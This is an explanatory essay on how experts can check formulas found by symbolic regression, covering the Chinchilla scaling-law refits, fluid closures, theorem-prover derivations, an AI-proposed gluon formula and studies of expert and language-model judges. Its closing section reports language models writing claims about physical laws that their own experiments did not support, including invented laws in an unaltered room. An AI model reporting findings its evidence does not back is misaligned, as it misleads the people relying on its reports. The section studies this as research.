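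An expert should first ask whoever ran the search for the other formulas it found, with their description lengths. The Pareto front isn't enough, since it can leave out the true formula, and so can a cut-off based on score. For example, keeping only the formulas within 7 nats of the winner would have narrowly excluded the Friedmann equation on the galaxy data. The expert should therefore add any formula that theory suggests, wherever it ranks.

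de França and Kronberger (2025), in *rEGGression*, describe a tool for exploring such lists. It can combine formulas from several runs and programs, including PySR, Operon and Bingo. In their example, it stores 100,000 formulas for data on the capacity of a battery. A user can ask for the most accurate formulas below a certain size, or only those that contain a particular pattern. If every formula on the front contains a hyperbolic tangent that the expert distrusts, the expert can ask for the best ones without it. The tool also lists the most common building blocks and lets users add their own formulas and fit the constants. It runs only from typed commands, though, and can't yet filter formulas by their units or by whether they always rise with a variable.

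A search can also collect different kinds of competing formulas from the start. In *Diversified Residual Symbolic Regression*, Ikeda, Nomura and Hamano (2026) divide the data into clusters and keep good formulas that fail on different clusters. An expert can then decide which measurements a formula may fit badly. They used a catalogue of stars to search for a formula relating mass to luminosity. Among the six most accurate of the shortest formulas from one run, the fourth and sixth were power laws, the form astronomers normally use, so an expert who saw only the most accurate formula would have missed them.

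The next step is to find where the rival formulas disagree. The table compares the expansion rates, in kilometres per second per megaparsec, from three formulas that Bartlett and colleagues fitted to the supernovae, calculated with their published constants. The last column is approximate because one of the constants has only two digits.

| Redshift | Friedmann equation | θ₀(1 + z)^(1+z) | Exponential, θ₀θ₁^(−(1+z)) |
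|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73 | 73 | 73 |
| 0.5 | 98 | 99 | 97 |
| 1 | 133 | 146 | 129 |
| 2 | 227 | 380 | 227 |
| 3 | 342 | 1,170 | 402 |

A precise measurement at redshift 2 would distinguish the second formula from the other two, but it couldn't distinguish the Friedmann equation from the exponential. That would take a measurement at another redshift, such as 3.

The expert can then compare the formulas by applying the same checks to each. A cosmologist might reject (1 + z)^(1+z) because no known form of matter or energy would put the redshift in the exponent, and keep the Friedmann equation because it follows from general relativity. That is a good reason to prefer the Friedmann equation, which also fits the supernova data about 4 nats better than (1 + z)^(1+z) and ranks lower only because its structure is penalised more.

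If several formulas remain, the expert can still rely on the predictions they share within the range of the data. All three formulas give an expansion rate between 97 and 99 at redshift 0.5, so anyone who needs only that number doesn't have to choose between them. Agreement outside that range is much weaker evidence. In the galaxy simulation, seven of the top ten formulas wrongly approached 63 or 64% of the Newtonian value at high accelerations.

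## Testing the formula on new data and deriving it from theory

Several formulas can fit the same data and pass the same checks on paper. To find out whether one of them is correct, an expert needs evidence from outside the formula, such as new measurements, a test of another result the formula implies, a trial in use, or a derivation from accepted theory.

### Data from outside the fitted range

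In the extrapolation task of the 2022 competition, R² was often negative and no program found the sine wave. De Franca and colleagues had generated the data from

f(x) = erf(0.22x) + 0.17 sin(5.5x)

The error function, erf, is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, and the sine adds a small ripple. At the highest noise level, the best-scoring formula, from a program called QLattice, followed the S-curve but had no ripple. At the middle noise level, the best-scoring formula matched the true curve in only part of the fitted range (−15 to 15) and was very different from it in the test range (15 to 40).

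The R² values are negative partly because the target varies so little beyond x = 15. The error function is almost exactly 1 there, so only the sine still varies, with a variance of 0.17²/2, or about 0.0145. A formula with a perfect S-curve and no sine would have an R² of about 0 in this region, although it would score about 0.98 on noise-free data from the fitted range. If it levelled off at 1.12 instead of 1, its R² beyond x = 15 would drop to about −1, but its predictions there would never be off by more than 0.29. Someone who only needs the approximate height of the plateau could still use it. A checker should therefore look at the size of the errors as well as R².

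The noise also hid the sine, because even at the lowest noise level the variance of the noise was about 0.04, nearly three times that of the sine. De Franca and colleagues accept that when many formulas agree inside the range and differ outside it, no algorithm can be expected to choose the right one without prior information.

Passing this test wouldn't have identified the formula either, because tanh(0.25x) stays within 0.04 of erf(0.22x) everywhere and within 0.002 beyond x = 15.

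How much an extrapolation test can reveal depends on what the true curve does in the new range. *Complex Equation Learner* includes a problem with this generating formula:

(2.84x² + 1.84x − 2.33) / (−0.66x² + 2.94x + 1.35)

The programs fitted data for x between −2 and 2, and the researchers tested the results out to −4 and 4. The true curve climbs from about 3 at x = 2 to about 20 at x = 4 because its denominator approaches zero. PySR's mean squared error, averaged over five runs, was 0.00005 inside the fitted range and 2.1 outside it. The program that *Complex Equation Learner* introduces had an error below 0.000001 in both regions.

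On a simpler problem, (0.53 − 2.94x)/(2.32x + 1.80), PySR's error was much smaller outside the fitted range than inside it. The formula's denominator is zero only at x = −0.78, so the difficult part of the curve is inside that range. Low error on new data is stronger evidence if the curve does something there that a wrong formula would probably miss.

### A consequence nobody fitted

A formula often implies results that its authors did not use to fit it. If they know one of these results from another source, they can check the formula against it. A well-known formula about language models failed this kind of check.

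Language models learn from text divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models to find out how best to divide a fixed amount of computing between a larger model and more text. They fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters (the model's weights), D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain if N and D were unlimited. The researchers chose the form of the equation and fitted only the constants, so this is ordinary rather than symbolic regression. They reported E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. They also trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 20 tokens per parameter.

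The formula implies its own best number of tokens per parameter. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a fixed budget fixes the product N × D, which we can call K. Making the model 1% larger then means using about 1% less text. The larger model lowers the loss by about α% of A/N^α, and the smaller amount of text raises it by about β% of B/D^β. At the best division, these two effects cancel:

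αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Replacing D with K/N and rearranging gives

D/N = (βB/(αA))^(2/(α+β)) × K^((α−β)/(α+β))

For Chinchilla, K is 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or 9.8 × 10²². With the printed constants, the first factor is 0.55 and the second is 168, so the formula gives an optimal ratio of about 93 tokens per parameter. By that ratio, Hoffmann and colleagues should have used the same budget to train a model with about 32 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens. But their two other methods of estimating the best ratio both gave roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

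Some of the disagreement comes from rounding. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found more precise exponents in comments that the original authors had left in their paper's source file. They also refitted all five constants. These are the recommendations at Chinchilla's budget:

| Constants | α | β | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 0.34 | 0.28 | 93 |
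| Before rounding | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 59 |
| Refitted | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 18 |

Rounding matters so much because K is enormous. Each increase of 0.01 in the exponent on K, (α − β)/(α + β), multiplies the recommendation by about 1.7, and rounding raised that exponent from 0.087 to 0.097. The recommendation also depends on the budget. Besiroglu and colleagues give about 70 for the original fit, and the unrounded constants produce that figure at about seven times Chinchilla's budget.

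Comparing predicted and measured losses would be a much less sensitive test. According to the refitted formula, using 93 tokens per parameter instead of 20 would raise the loss only from 1.974 to 1.980. An expert could easily overlook this 0.3% difference, although making up for it would take about a quarter more compute.

### Refitting the formula

Besiroglu and colleagues didn't have the original data, so they reconstructed part of it from a published chart. The position of each dot gave a model's size and computing budget, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 training runs and left out five that had unusually high losses and very little training text for the model's size.

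The printed constants fitted these data badly. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 raises the data term, B/D^β, by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The unrounded constants fitted much better, but their log-likelihood was still 42 nats below that of the refitted ones. The original authors confirmed that the optimiser had stopped before it reached the best values because their program averaged the errors over the training runs instead of adding them up.

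The original paper also gave a confidence interval that a statistician could have questioned without seeing the data. The interval was 0.454 to 0.455 for β/(α + β), the exponent that determines how quickly the best model size grows with the budget. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that such a narrow interval would require about 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann and colleagues had probably done fewer than 500.

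The refitted formula agrees with the two other methods, which is good evidence for a ratio of around 20 tokens per parameter at compute budgets like Chinchilla's. The evidence is weaker for larger budgets. At 10²⁶ operations (about 170 times Chinchilla's budget) or more, the refitted formula is consistent with any ratio from 4 to 40.

When Besiroglu and colleagues put the five unusual runs back in their replication, they reported a best ratio of 25.6. But the constants they print for that fit give 25.6 only at a budget of about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, and about 6 at Chinchilla's budget. In the same fit, B rises from 2,085 to 12,530, with a standard error of 61,650. The data therefore constrain B by itself too weakly for its value to be interpreted.

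Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found a different problem in the original paper. The parameter counts it lists differ by up to 15.2% from those a standard formula gives for the models' dimensions. They refitted the constants with each of three versions of the counts and still got about 20 tokens per parameter.

They then deliberately distorted the counts. Multiplying every count by the same number hardly affected the exponents, because A changed to compensate. Adding the same number to every count had a larger effect. As the adjustment went from subtracting about 40 million parameters to adding about 40 million, α rose from 0.20 to 0.48, and the best ratio began to change with the budget. The smallest model has only 42 million parameters, so this adjustment greatly changes its count but barely affects that of the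 largest, which has about 16 billion. Researchers can make a similar change without noticing, because some count the parameters that convert tokens into numbers and others don't. An expert checking the formula should therefore ask exactly what N includes.

These refits all keep the original form of the formula, so they can't show whether a different form would be better. *Skaling* (2026) compares it with an alternative on a shared collection of training runs. The two forms had similar R² values, 0.995 for the original and 0.998 for the alternative, but the original's error was about three times the alternative's when predicting losses for model sizes outside the fitted range. On the most distant test points, the two were almost equally accurate, but when the researchers fitted them to only an L-shaped selection of the runs, the original's error on those points was about six times as large.

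### Equations that failed in use

A formula can predict accurately and still fail when it becomes part of a larger calculation. Simulations of the atmosphere and oceans divide the fluid into cells and can't represent motion smaller than a cell. They rely on a closure, a formula that estimates the effect of the small motions from the larger ones. Jakhar and colleagues searched for closures in data from highly detailed simulations, as they describe in *Learning Closed-form Equations for Subgrid-scale Closures from High-fidelity Data* (2023). One of the equations they found has the form

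τ = (Δ²/c) × [(∂u/∂x)² + (∂u/∂y)²]

Here u is the fluid's velocity in the x direction, Δ is the width over which the researchers averaged the flow, and τ is the contribution of the smaller motions. The mean fitted value of c was 11.72 for one common way of averaging the flow and 11.38 for another.

A known series expansion gives c = 12, and a simplified argument gives the same value. Suppose the velocity u has a constant slope s across a cell of width Δ. The contribution of the small motions is the average of u² minus the square of the average of u, which is the variance of u within the cell. Positions spread evenly across the cell have variance Δ²/12, so the variance of u is s²Δ²/12.

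Simulations that used the closure became unstable, even though it fitted the data closely, had a recognisable constant and matched a formula derived from theory. When researchers test the fit, they calculate the closure's output from the correct flow every time. In a simulation, the closure changes the flow that it takes as its next input, so errors can build up.

An expert could have found a serious weakness with algebra. In a two-dimensional flow, the rate at which the closure exchanges energy with the larger motions is proportional to

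τ_xx × ∂u/∂x + τ_xy × (∂u/∂y + ∂v/∂x) + τ_yy × ∂v/∂y

where v is the velocity in the y direction. If the fluid can't be compressed, ∂v/∂y is always the negative of ∂u/∂x. Suppose the four slopes ∂u/∂x, ∂u/∂y, ∂v/∂x and ∂v/∂y are 1, 2, 3 and −1. Without the common factor Δ²/c, the closure gives τ_xx = 1² + 2² = 5, τ_yy = 3² + (−1)² = 10 and τ_xy = 1 × 3 + 2 × (−1) = 1. The energy exchange is then

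5 × 1 + 1 × (2 + 3) + 10 × (−1) = 0

The result is also zero for any other slopes. Real small-scale motions take energy from the larger flow in some places and return it in others, but this closure does neither. It therefore can't remove energy that builds up at the smallest scales of the simulation, which helps to explain the instability. Predicted values of τ can closely match the true ones despite this flaw, because a small error in τ can eliminate the entire exchange of energy.

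### Deriving a fitted formula from axioms

The closure's derivation used only the first term of a series, so it didn't prevent this failure. A derivation shows that a formula follows from premises, so an expert needs to know those premises. Some software makes them explicit.

In *AI Descartes* (2021), Cornelio and colleagues describe a two-stage system. First, symbolic regression produces candidate formulas from data. Then an automated theorem prover, a program that searches for logical proofs, tries to derive each candidate from a list of axioms about the subject.

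For example, a charge q moving at speed v around a circle of radius r acts as a small magnet. A physicist could derive its strength, called the magnetic moment, from four facts:

1. The magnetic moment is the current multiplied by the area of the circle.
2. The current is the charge divided by the time for one orbit.
3. One orbit takes 2πr/v.
4. The area is πr².

The current is therefore qv/(2πr), and multiplying it by πr² gives qvr/2. From noisy data, the system found 0.5022qvr. This formula can't be derived from the axioms, because they give a constant of exactly 0.5. The system can instead check whether the axioms imply the formula for some value of the constant, and in this case they do.

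These are the results for five textbook formulas from the Feynman database for which background theory was available, with the first one simplified:

| Quantity | Formula found | Derivable as found | Derivable for some constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focal length of a lens | 0.9979/(1/d₁ + n/d₂) | No | Yes |
| Angular frequency of a charge in a magnetic field | qvB/p | Yes | – |
| Drift speed of an ion | 0.9993μqV/d | No | Yes |
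| Electric field in an insulator | 0.9960σ/(ε(1 + χ)) | No | Yes |
| Magnetic moment of an orbiting charge | 0.5022qvr | No | Yes |

The system derived only one of the five formulas exactly as it had found it. In the other four, the fitted constant differed from its theoretical value by between 0.07% and 0.44%. Leaving the constant free makes the test more practical but weaker. The formula 0.6qvr would also pass, although it is 20% too high, so an expert should compare the fitted constant with the theoretical one separately.

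Even with free constants, a yes-or-no test would reject many useful approximations. The usual formula for a pendulum's period, for instance, is accurate only for small swings and doesn't follow exactly from Newton's laws. Kahlmeyer and colleagues consider "distance to derivability" the system's main innovation. It measures how far a formula that can't be derived is from what the theory implies, and the user can weigh this distance against the formula's fit to the data.

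If the prover finds no derivation, the formula may be wrong, the axioms may be incomplete or wrong, or the prover may not have searched long enough. For example, a prover given only the physics known before 1900 could not have derived Planck's radiation law.

*Evolving Scientific Discovery by Unifying Data and Background Knowledge with AI Hilbert* (2023) presents another system that combines data with axioms in a single search. Using the axioms in the search may make a correct formula easier to find from little data, but consistency with them is then no longer an independent test of the result. The paper's comparison with other programs counts AI-Descartes as successful if the correct formula is anywhere among its candidates, but PySR only if its best candidate is correct. It also runs AI-Descartes without its theorem prover, so it doesn't test the part that checks derivations.

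### A proved formula for gluons

In February 2026, physicists published a formula that an AI model had guessed from a few worked cases. It concerns gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists calculate the probability of a collision or decay from a quantity called its amplitude. Each gluon has one of two spin orientations, called plus and minus. Textbook arguments suggested that the amplitude is zero in the simplest approximation, called tree level, when exactly one gluon is minus. *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can be nonzero if the gluons' momenta are aligned in a special way.

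They calculated the amplitudes for three to six gluons by hand. The expression for six had 32 terms. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), GPT-5.2 Pro simplified these expressions for the case in which one gluon decays into all the others, noticed a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons, n:

A = (1/2^(n−2)) × the product of (sg(m, m+1) + sg(1, 2…m)) for m = 2 to n − 1

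Each sg is the sign, +1 or −1, of a quantity calculated from the momenta, and "2…m" means the combined momentum of gluons 2 to m. Every bracket is −2, 0 or 2, so the amplitude is −1, 0 or 1.

The four-gluon case is short enough to check by hand. The physicists' original expression was

½ × (sg₂₃ × sg₄₁ + sg₁₂ × sg₃₄)

and the new formula reduces to

¼ × (sg₁₂ + sg₂₃) × (sg₃₄ + sg₄₁)

After some simplification, a pair of numbers (x, y) describes each gluon, and the four pairs must add up to (0, 0). The sign sgᵢⱼ is that of yᵢxⱼ − xᵢyⱼ. Here are three examples:

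| Gluon 1 | Gluon 2 | Gluon 3 | Gluon 4 | Original expression | New formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−3, −3) | (1, 3) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| (−3, −3.5) | (1, 3) | (1, −1) | (1, 1.5) | −1 | −1 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (−2, −1) | −1 | 0 |

The last row breaks one of the formula's conditions, so it is not a counterexample. The formula applies only if a straight line through (0, 0) can separate gluon 1 from all the others, and there gluons 1 and 3 have the same pair of numbers. Someone who copied the formula without this condition could get a wrong answer with only four gluons.

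Agreement for three to six gluons doesn't prove that the pattern continues. For example, if every pair of points on a circle is joined by a straight line, one to five points divide the circle into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. Six points give at most 31, not the 32 that doubling would give.

An internal OpenAI model then worked on the gluon problem for about 12 hours, arrived at the same formula and proved it. The proof starts from a recursion, a rule that builds each amplitude from those for fewer gluons. In the decay case, all but one of the terms in the recursion vanish, and the remaining term can be rewritten as the proposed formula. According to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), the physicists spent a week breaking down the solution, checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper.

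Guevara and colleagues report these checks on the formula:

- **Recursion.** They confirmed by hand that the formula satisfies the Berends–Giele recursion, a standard method that is equivalent to adding up all the Feynman diagrams (the individual ways the process can happen).
- **Soft theorem.** As the energy of one gluon falls to zero, the amplitude must become the amplitude for the remaining gluons multiplied by a known factor.
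- **Cyclicity.** The amplitude must stay the same if the gluons keep their circular order but the list starts from a different one.
- **U(1) decoupling.** If one gluon moves through every position in the order, the resulting amplitudes must add up to zero.
- **Kleiss–Kuijf relations.** These are further equations that connect the amplitudes for different orders.

The soft theorem is easy to check for the fourth gluon. The theorem's known factor is ½(sg₃₄ + sg₄₁), which is half of the last bracket in the four-gluon formula. The rest of the formula, ½(sg₁₂ + sg₂₃), is the three-gluon amplitude. But Guevara and colleagues say none of the properties they tested is evident from direct inspection, so even a specialist couldn't have confirmed the formula by reading it.

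Other physicists have since checked parts of the result. *Amplitudes in self-dual (higher-spin) theories* (2026) recalculates the four-gluon amplitude by a different method and gets the same answer. This supports the starting point for the pattern but doesn't test the formula for larger numbers of gluons. The paper also reproduces the four-particle result from *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), which extends the work to gravitons, the hypothetical particles that carry gravity.

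The proof covers every number of gluons, which no set of worked examples could do. But it shows only that the formula follows from the standard theory of gluons, at tree level and under the stated conditions. King notes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) that proof settles claims in mathematics, whereas empirical science depends on experiment. An experiment would be difficult here because the required alignment can't occur with ordinary momenta in our spacetime. It needs complex-valued momenta or a spacetime with two time dimensions, as Miller also notes in *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026).

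The older belief that these amplitudes are zero also rested on a sound argument, but one that assumed the momenta had no special alignment. Physicists had often relied on its conclusion without checking that assumption.

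## How much an expert's approval is worth

Without new data or a derivation, people may have to rely on the approval of an expert who has read the formula. We can treat this approval as a measurement. Its usefulness depends on how often the expert approves correct formulas and how often they approve wrong ones.

Suppose an expert reads 40 formulas, half of them correct, and approves 18 of the correct ones and 8 of the wrong ones. An approval is 2.25 times as likely for a correct formula as for a wrong one (90% compared with 40%). If one in five formulas from a search is correct, this expert's approval raises the probability that a formula is correct from 20% to 36%. A rejection lowers it to 4%, so it is more informative than an approval.

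The main studies of people judging formulas don't report both of these rates for experts, but they do show what can influence a verdict.

### One expert's trust in COVID-19 formulas

In one part of the 2022 competition, programs had to forecast COVID-19 cases, hospitalisations and deaths in New York State two weeks ahead. They could use the previous two weeks of data, including vaccinations, mask mandates and school closures. Each program ran ten times for each outcome, and de Franca and colleagues kept the formula with the highest R² on the test data.

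An infectious-disease specialist, who was also one of the paper's authors, then rated each formula on the statement "I trust this model", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Her screen showed the formula, the name of the program, R², a simplicity score and two plots comparing predictions with the real numbers. De Franca and colleagues combined accuracy, simplicity and trust into one score:

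| Rank | Program | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | uDSR | 5.75 |
| 2 | QLattice | 5.21 |
| 3 | GeneticEngine | 4.99 |
| 4 | Operon | 4.80 |
| 5 | Bingo | 4.66 |
| 6 | PySR | 4.17 |
| 7 | PS-Tree | 3.15 |
| 8 | E2ET | 2.72 |

The combined score is the harmonic mean of three parts, so it is low if any of them is low. R² can't exceed 1, so a harmonic mean that included R² itself would always be below 3. The scores go up to 5.75, so the calculation probably used ranks, as in the rest of the competition.

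Readers cannot work out the trust ratings from these scores. Suppose the best of the eight programs on each measure gets 8 points and the worst gets 1. A program with 8 for accuracy, 8 for simplicity and 4 for trust has a harmonic mean of 6, and swapping its simplicity and trust points gives the same mean. The specialist may therefore have trusted another program's formulas more than uDSR's. De Franca and colleagues describe uDSR's model as comparatively simple and plausible, with one interaction between variables and good predictions.

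Even the original ratings couldn't show what reading the formula contributed. The specialist saw the formula, its predictions, the real curve and the program's name together, so she might have given a formula a 4 because its predictions followed the curve closely. The program's name might also have influenced her. To isolate the effect of the formula, other specialists would have to rate the same screens with the formula removed.

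The R² on the screen was also likely to overstate how well a formula could forecast. It was the best result from ten runs on the same test data. The test periods were three-week blocks between five-week blocks of training data, so a formula could score well without being able to predict a new wave after the data ended.

De Franca and colleagues caution that the specialist first had to decide what "interpretable" meant to her, and that rating many models separately may have distorted the results. She could have compared them in pairs instead, but eight formulas make 28 pairs, so the three outcomes would have required 84 comparisons rather than 24 ratings. She could examine a formula only if it was a reasonable size, so her ratings of the longest ones must have depended mainly on the plots and scores. De Franca and colleagues also call such ratings "snapshots", because other researchers can't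 reproduce them for a new program as easily as they can calculate R².

Nobody knows the true formula for the epidemic, if there is one, so the ratings can't show how often the specialist's trust was justified.

### Comparing a formula with the correct one

Matsubara and colleagues avoided that problem by using physics equations. They recruited 23 volunteers who had or were studying for doctorates in fields from physics to medical nutrition. The volunteers saw the true equation beside one that a program had found, and rated how similar the two were from 1 (completely different) to 5 (equivalent).

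Matsubara and colleagues compared these ratings with R² and with normalised edit distance. Edit distance is the smallest number of node insertions, deletions or renamings needed to turn one expression tree into the other. The normalised version divides this number by the size of the true equation and caps the result at 1. Differences in the values of constants don't count.

For example, the law of friction, F = μN, has a tree of three nodes. These are two wrong versions of it, where d is an irrelevant variable with tiny values:

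| Formula | Edits needed | Normalised distance | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| μN + d | 2 | 0.67 | Almost 1 |
| 2μN | 1 | 0.33 | Negative |

The second formula is closer to the law in structure, although it doubles every prediction.

The volunteers' ratings had a correlation of −0.416 with edit distance and 0.005 with R². They tended to give higher ratings to equations that needed fewer edits, so people who know the true equation seem to judge similarity by structure more than by accuracy. But edit distance accounts for only about 17% of the variance in the ratings.

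The choice of equations may have made R² look less relevant than it usually is. Matsubara and colleagues used only the 24 problems where the equation with the best R² differed from the one with the smallest edit distance and came from a different program. Their p-values are also about what 550 independent ratings would give, roughly the number from 23 people each rating 24 problems. Ratings by the same person, or of the same equation, are not fully independent, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest.

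An expert checking a new formula has no correct one to compare it with. They can judge whether the formula is plausible, but people can invent plausible equations that describe nothing real. *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark made of such equations. A language model proposed new terms for equations in chemistry, biology, physics and materials science, and the benchmark's designers combined them with known terms. They kept 128 equations that passed several checks, including a review by experts for plausibility.

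We can't use these equations to estimate how often experts approve invented ones, because the 128 include only those that passed. But they show that an equation can pass an expert's plausibility check even though someone made up part of it.

### Missing a large error in a visible formula

An expert's approval is also worth less if reading a formula makes its mistakes harder to notice. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, found this effect among laypeople. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices, most with help from a linear regression.

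Some participants saw the model's coefficients, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two inputs (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Both versions gave the same rounded predictions for almost every apartment, so differences in participants' behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

The two-input formula adds $1,000 for each square foot and $350,000 for each bathroom. This works reasonably well for ordinary apartments, but neither version accounts for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. In a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, the two extra bathrooms add $700,000.

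In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve more, the last two of which were unusual. Participants with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. Those who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing the model's predictions.

However, when the model overpriced the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw the coefficients of either version corrected the error less than people who saw none. The result was the same in the second experiment, which had 750 new participants and used prices a tenth as high to resemble those in the rest of the United States.

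For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the coefficients didn't significantly affect how far people moved from the model's prediction, but it made their estimates of the actual price less accurate. People without a model made better estimates for this apartment than people with one. For ordinary apartments, having a model helped, and participants would have done even better by copying its predictions.

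Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that participants overlooked the strange combination of rooms because the coefficients gave them too much to take in. The excessive price the model predicted may also have influenced the estimates of people who could simulate the model well, because they had just written that price down.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they knew there would be a model. Seeing the model's coefficients then made no significant difference to how well they corrected its mistakes. This supports writing down a judgement before reading a formula. But participants also practised on only three apartments and no longer had to guess the model's predictions, so the experiment doesn't show which change mattered.

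The fourth experiment, with 800 people, tested more cleanly whether people had overlooked the unusual combination of rooms. Participants didn't guess the model's predictions, but those who saw the coefficients were still worse at correcting large errors. Half the participants saw a message pointing out the unusual combination. They moved further from the model's predictions, and among them, those who saw the coefficients no longer differed significantly from those who didn't.

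The experiments also suggest caution in relying on what people say about whether they trust a model. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-input formula reported 0.25 points more confidence in the model, on a five-point scale, than those who saw only the eight-input model's predictions. But both groups followed the model equally closely, and the difference in confidence wasn't significant in the second experiment.

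Someone who sells apartments might have noticed the extra bathrooms at once, so these error rates may not apply to experts. The readable formula also helped the researchers, who designed the unusual apartments after seeing that the coefficient for bathrooms was very large.

The researchers were looking for inputs that would make the model fail, while the participants were trying to price apartments. An expert who is asked only whether a formula looks right may behave more like the participants. It is better to ask the expert to look for a case where the formula gives an absurd answer. An engineer can do this with the impedance formula by checking what it gives when the coil is removed.

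### Readers who are impressed by mathematics

People may also approve of a formula just because it is mathematical. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, tested this on 200 people with postgraduate degrees and experience of reading research. Each person judged the quality of two studies, one in evolutionary anthropology and one in sociology, from their abstracts. Eriksson had given one of the abstracts an extra sentence containing an equation from an unrelated paper, which made no sense there.

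Eriksson found that participants tended to rate the abstract with the equation higher. The equation appeared in different abstracts for different participants, so a real difference in quality between the studies couldn't explain the result.

According to the paper's abstract, the effect didn't appear among people with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine. But Good Authority's commentary *The Nonsense Math Effect* (2013) reports that people with degrees in the medical sciences were impressed too. The study had only 200 participants from many fields, so either conclusion about medicine probably depends on a small group.

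The experiment is indirect evidence about expert review, because participants weren't asked to check or use a formula, and most formulas from symbolic regression at least fit some data. It suggests that a reviewer's knowledge of mathematics matters as well as their knowledge of the subject, especially in fields where researchers rarely work with equations.

In medicine, part of the case for using formulas is how clinicians react to them. In *A flexible symbolic regression method for constructing interpretable clinical prediction models*, La Cava, Lee and colleagues (2023) adapted a program called FEAT to find short, accurate formulas from electronic health records. They argue that many such models will need to be intuitive for clinicians if they are to be used widely while limiting the risks to patients.

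An expert who finds a formula intuitive may still be unable to catch its mistakes. If clinicians had only rated how intuitive the kidney equation was, they might have given it high marks despite its race coefficient.

In a more useful review, clinicians would make decisions about a set of patients, including some for whom the formula is known to be wrong. Half the clinicians would see the formula and its predictions, and half would see only the predictions. The reviewers could count how often each group overruled wrong predictions and how often it overruled correct ones.

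### Explanations written by language models

Experts who find a formula hard to read can ask a language model to explain it, but then need to know whether the explanation is accurate. Mayrhuber and colleagues checked this by having a second language model reconstruct each formula from its explanation. An explanation passed if the outputs of the original and reconstructed formulas never differed by more than 2% of the target's standard deviation on the test inputs.

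The first model began with a sentence about the overall trend. If the explanation failed, it tried again in more detail, up to a full account of every term. Overall, 84% of 250 runs passed:

| Data | R² of the formulas | Runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.40–0.45 | 80% |
| Friedman #1, a standard test problem | 0.70–0.79 | 62% |
| Friedman #2, the impedance problem | 0.997 | 100% |
| Synthetic polynomial | 0.990 | 88% |
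| Synthetic trigonometric | 0.12–0.30 | 90% |

The trigonometric formulas had an R² between 0.12 and 0.30, so their typical error was 84 to 94% of the target's standard deviation. The explanations that passed were therefore at least 40 times closer to the formulas than the formulas were to the data.

The 84% may also overstate how much the explanations conveyed. When a reconstruction failed, the second model could try again, given its wrong answer and the size of the error. Most successful runs needed only the second level of detail, which requires each term and the direction of its effect. Directions alone can't determine a coefficient to within 2%, so the explanations must have contained more than that level required, or the feedback must have helped.

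Both roles used the same small language model, Llama 3 8B, and larger models may do better. Mayrhuber and colleagues didn't test the explanations on people, but they suggest doing so to find out whether the short explanations are useful to experts.

### Language models as judges

Researchers also use language models to judge proposed laws. A judge may have to decide whether a law is correct and whether the evidence supports it, and the two answers can differ. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored correctness and support from the evidence separately.

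Twelve language models worked in simulated rooms with balls and boxes. In 14 of the 15 rooms, one law of physics was different. For example, heavier objects might fall more slowly, or two red balls might attract each other. The models could move objects, build instruments and run experiments, but nobody told them that a law had changed. Each model then wrote a report.

Another language model, GPT-6.1-Sol, compared the reports with the true laws and the records of the experiments. A report counted as correct if it identified the changed law, including which objects it affected and under what conditions. It counted as supported if the recorded experiments justified all its claims, with the degree of certainty it expressed. The published percentages for the 14 altered rooms correspond to these numbers of reports:

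| | Supported | Not supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7 | 18 | 25 |
| Not correct | 63 | 416 | 479 |
| Total | 70 | 434 | 504 |

All seven reports that passed both tests came from GPT-6-Astra. The judge considered 41 of its 42 reports supported but only eight correct. Someone who approved every supported report would have approved nearly all of them, although most didn't identify the law. Many of those that didn't were incomplete rather than false. One showed that two red balls attracted each other but not how the force changed with distance.

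Claude-Opus-5 had the opposite problem, with seven correct reports and none that counted as supported. One possible reason is that a single unsupported claim was enough to fail a report. If a report makes 20 claims and each has a 90% chance of being supported, all 20 will be supported only about 12% of the time. A report with one careless claim lowers the total score as much as one that is mostly guesswork.

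The fifteenth room had ordinary physics, so it tested whether the models would invent a law. The judge rejected 13 of the 36 reports on this room for false claims about altered laws or for unsupported explanations. In one rejected report, DeepSeek-Flash concluded that a grey tile had less friction, because a ball travelled further on it after an equal push. But the ball was already moving before each push, so a difference in starting speed could explain the result.

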